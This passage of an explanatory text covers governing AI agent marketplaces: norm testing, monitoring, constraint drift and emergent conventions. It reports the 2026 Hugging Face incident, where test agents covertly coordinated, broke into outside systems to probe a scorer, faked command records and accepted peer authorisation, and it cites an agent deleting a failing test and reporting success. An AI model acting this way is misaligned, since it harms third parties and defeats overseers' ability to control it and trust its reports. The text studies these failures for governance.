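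The operator can avoid this problem when a program can determine the outcome from records, as in Abdullah X's experiments. Software can check what price a buyer paid or whether her address left the server too early. If the operator still needs a judge, for instance to spot hints about the buyer's spending limit, it should include messages whose correct classification it already knows and report how many of these the judge gets wrong.

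Real incentives are the hardest to reproduce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made supplies scarce and gave the agents no institutions to protect them, so benevolence probably mattered more in CIVA than it would in a regulated market without such shortages. Nobody gained or lost real money in Chen's games either. On the marketplace, sellers will rewrite their agents' instructions when they find a profitable way to cheat. An auditor running test sales of defective laptops could approximate that incentive by letting the testers keep whatever they gain from undetected cheating. The buyers would have to be testers too, so that no customer loses money.

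### Results that should stop a launch

One breach of a built-in norm should stop the launch, however many test runs were clean. If a seller receives even one buyer's address before that buyer has paid, the design has a fault that somebody needs to find.

Some breaches of sanctioned norms are inevitable, so the decision to open depends on limits set in advance. The operator should compare each limit with the upper bound on the breach rate, not the observed rate. Suppose it will tolerate price coordination in at most 2 per cent of markets. A test of 300 independent markets with one case of coordination would pass, because the upper bound is about 1.6 per cent. With two cases it would fail, because the bound rises to 2.1 per cent. A test of 100 markets with no cases would also fail, because the bound is 3 per cent. The operator would then need more runs before opening, even though it had found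 no coordination.

The operator should delay the launch if the system breaks a limit, even if its average result is good. For example, if the worst tenth of sales fails the fair-dealing criterion, the launch should wait even if most buyers do well. The operator should also delay if a small, plausible increase in the share of dishonest sellers pushes the system far beyond a limit, unless admission checks can keep that share down. After changing a norm to fix a failure, the operator should repeat the whole test with new scenarios, since the change may have caused a different problem.

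Chen recommends approving a rule provisionally, and only for the agents and conditions tested. If a quarter of sellers later switch to a model that the test didn't include, the operator can no longer rely on the result.

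## Monitoring the running system and revising its norms

A norm set that passed its tests can stop serving the values behind it even if nobody changes it. Agents pass work to helpers that never received the norms, sellers switch to new models, agents develop their own habits, and people change their minds about what they want. The marketplace operator therefore needs to watch how its norms work in real trade and have a procedure for changing them.

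The operator should track breach rates separately for each model version, because an average can obscure the effect of new agents. Suppose 5 per cent of sellers switch to a model whose agents hide defects in 20 per cent of sales, while everyone else's agents do so in 2 per cent. The overall rate rises only to 2.9 per cent. Breach rates also won't reflect a change in people's values. If a new survey put the weight of fair dealing at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the operator's earlier calculation would favour keeping offers confidential over publishing them, however well agents were following the existing norm.

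### Constraints that get lost between agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for cases where a safety rule loses force as a task moves through a system of agents. The rule may still appear in the original prompt but no longer govern the action that matters. To keep its force, the rule must reach the agent that is about to act and stay attached to that agent's authority. It must also be possible to check the action against the rule and to tell afterwards, from the records, why the system allowed it.

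The paper describes five kinds of drift, with examples from teams of coding agents:

- Memory: a summary turns "do not delete outside auth" (the login code) into "clean up irrelevant files".
- Authority: an agent with permission to read the settings starts editing them.
- Information flow: a secret key ends up in a message between agents.
- Accountability: the log records a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it.
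- Utility: an agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

Li and colleagues tested part of this on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. They replayed the runs with a filter on the final answer, then with a check on every channel they could observe. The table shows the percentage of runs with a leak.

| | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of these |
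|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.2 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 68.8 |
| Check on every channel | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

An operator who looked only at final answers would think the filter had nearly solved the problem. A replay cannot show how agents would have reacted to the missing information, or whether they would have found another way to pass it on. It also counts leaks without showing why agents stopped following the rule. Agents that never thought the rule covered internal messages would produce the same figures.

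As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose storing each rule as a signed record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date. Before a critical action, such as sending data outside the system, software checks that the agent is using the current version. On the marketplace, a selling agent with last month's norms could not make a binding offer until it fetched the new ones. The check works only if the software identifies what an action does, so a subtle hint about a buyer's spending limit could still get through.

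### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents can also develop shared habits without instructions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using an earlier version of the game in which Flint and colleagues rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same word. In this version, agents in groups of 24 chose from ten letters and did not know they belonged to a group.

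Groups settled on a single letter by about the 15th round with three of the four models, but took longer with Llama 2. Groups of 200 reached agreement at a similar speed.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept a letter that had just matched 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time. They had no clear preference at first, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. By the third meeting they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. Groups then tended to settle on M, which nobody could have predicted from the agents' first choices.

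The researchers also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to do so ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any such agents.

The letters had no meaning, the agents earned points just for agreeing, and the models are now old. So the experiment shows that conventions can form quickly, but it doesn't show how often harmful ones would form in a market. One risk is that a convention changes what the words of a norm mean. Suppose selling agents start to describe any battery that still works as having "normal wear". Each defect statement has the right format, but a buyer who takes the phrase literally pays too much.

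### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared in August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

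The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

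The agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages. The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed its evaluations.

By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas, and more than 50 agents joined in within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

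The agents had quickly worked out how to produce their flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting them.

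New conventions helped the agents coordinate. Agents used "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and the practice spread. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

The conventions also sometimes restrained the group. In one case, an agent asked for consent to email the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. But in another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

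### How much the agents influenced one another

The records clearly show that agents used one another's discoveries and took on work that others assigned. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

Some agents also accepted permission from their peers. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no agent had the authority to give it. This closely resembles the authority drift that Li and colleagues had described in May.

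It is less clear how many agents would have behaved badly without the message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually receptive. To measure the board's influence, researchers would need to compare agents on the same tasks with and without it, and neither report provides that comparison.

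The agents' stated reasons don't settle the question either. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers; an agent could have several motives. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model.

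OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents are supposed to work together, but the independent investigation did not cover training. The set-up also mattered, as models in a later test were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human.

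### Warning signs and triggers for review

An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They closed a known security hole, and the evaluations resumed. If they had also reviewed the isolation rule, they would have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were writing to each other.

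Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on the evaluations involved. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

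The marketplace operator should likewise decide in advance what will trigger a review. Suppose it inspects 200 laptops a week and normally finds hidden defects in four of them (2 per cent). If it starts a review whenever inspectors find nine or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about once a year. If the true rate rises to 5 per cent, the operator has a 67 per cent chance of noticing in the first week and 89 per cent within two.

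Some triggers don't need a statistical threshold:

- a single breach of a built-in norm
- a new model version that reaches 5 per cent of sales
- a phrase or pricing pattern that spreads rapidly among selling agents
- a complaint about a harm that no norm covers

The operator should keep its records where agents can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied contained faked records of commands or their results. The fakes they spotted were small tests, but the agents were developing the technique to deceive the scorer.

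### Writing norms while the system runs

Software can also propose new norms from what it observes. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, built a program called IRON that does this for simulated cars at a junction. This is known as online norm synthesis, because the program works while the cars are driving. It repeats five steps:

1. Observe the cars and record what each one could see before it moved.
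2. Detect conflicts, which here means collisions.
3. Propose a norm that forbids the move that led to the collision in the same situation, such as driving on when a car is approaching from the left.
4. Evaluate each norm by what happens when cars obey it and when they break it.
5. Refine the norm set by merging successful norms into more general ones, and by narrowing or dropping norms that work badly.

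The fourth step is to check whether a norm is effective and whether it is necessary. Suppose cars obey a norm 100 times and collide in three of those cases, and break it 20 times and collide in 12. The norm is effective because obeying it usually prevents a collision, and necessary because breaking it often causes one. If only one of the 20 breaches had ended in a collision, the norm would probably restrict drivers for little benefit.

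This method works only if some agents break the norms, because the violations show which norms are necessary. A built-in norm produces no violations, so the marketplace operator would have to test in a simulation whether it is necessary.

Collisions are also much easier to detect than unfair deals. A buyer may take weeks to discover a worn battery, by which time the program may have credited the wrong norm. Because somebody has to define what counts as a conflict, the program can't detect that people's idea of fair dealing has changed. The marketplace operator could use such a program to suggest norms, but should not let it adopt them.

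### What to automate and who decides

People can't always respond fast enough, and a committee that meets once a month is too slow for an incident that unfolds in about a day. For example, agents found their first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and by early the next morning they had spread through much of its infrastructure.

However, fully automatic revision would be easy to manipulate. If software turned common practice into norms, a few persistent agents might change the norms by changing the practice, as they did in some of Ashery and colleagues' groups. Li and colleagues would let a learning system propose changes to a rule, but not rewrite the rule to improve its own results.

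It makes sense to let software impose temporary restrictions but require a person to approve any change that is permanent or more permissive. For example, the software could suspend a model version that starts leaking buyers' addresses. Even a short suspension costs honest sellers money, and a rival could try to trigger one with false complaints, so the suspension should end after 72 hours unless a person renews it.

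Frequent changes also have drawbacks. Developers have to retest their agents, more agents work from outdated norms, and nobody can judge a norm until the agents' behaviour has settled. The operator could make routine changes four times a year and make faster ones only for serious harm.

Ostrom calls rules about who may change other rules "collective-choice rules". The marketplace's could look like this:

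| Change | Who may propose it | Who approves it | Who hears objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restriction | Monitoring software or staff | A manager, within 72 hours | An independent reviewer, the same day |
| Message format | Developers or the operator | The operator, after 30 days' notice | The panel of buyers and sellers |
| What fair dealing or privacy requires | Anyone affected, including previous owners | The panel of buyers and sellers | An independent reviewer |

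Anyone who contests a change needs access to the evidence. On their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts selected by the company, which turned out to contain roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They received a nearly complete set only on their third visit, and it considerably changed their understanding of the incident. If the marketplace operator chose which sales a reviewer could see, it could make almost any norm look successful.

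### A complaint about a battery

Suppose a buyer complains that her laptop's battery holds only 60 per cent of its original capacity, although the defect statement described the battery's condition as "normal wear". The selling agent had the 60 per cent figure on file. Its developer argues that the agent complied with the norm because the statement did mention the battery.

The operator checks 1,000 recent statements from agents that knew of a battery capacity below 80 per cent. It finds that 310 of them said "normal wear" without giving a figure, compared with 40 in a similar sample six months earlier. Nobody seems to have instructed the agents to do this. Penalising one seller would not change what the phrase has come to mean, so the operator proposes an addition to the norm:

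> If the agent has received a figure for the battery's capacity, the statement MUST include the most recent figure.

The panel agrees to a four-week trial with half of the sellers, chosen at random. The operator assigns each seller, rather than each listing, to a version so that no agent has to follow both. It will return to the old wording if completed sales fall by more than 5 per cent or hidden defects increase. Negotiations already under way continue under the version they began with.

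Inspectors then examine 200 laptops from each group and find undisclosed defects in 24 sold under the old wording and 10 sold under the new. Sales hold steady, while the rate of undisclosed defects falls from 12 to 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction is about 1.6 to 12.4 percentage points, so the new wording probably helps, but the operator can't be sure how much.

As a side effect, some sellers in the trial also stop giving their agents the battery figure, which raises the share of listings without one from 8 to 19 per cent. The operator adds a second requirement that the seller either upload the laptop's own battery report before listing it or have the statement say "battery not tested". In a second trial, the share with no figure falls to 6 per cent.

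One seller objects that battery reports from older laptops are often inaccurate. The independent reviewer partly agrees, and lets sellers add a note about accuracy as long as they still give the figure. The panel approves the norm for 12 months, after which it lapses unless the panel renews it.

The operator keeps the old wording in case it has to reverse the change, but restoring the wording might not restore the old behaviour. By then, buying agents may have learned to reject any laptop without a battery figure, and they could keep doing so after the reversal.
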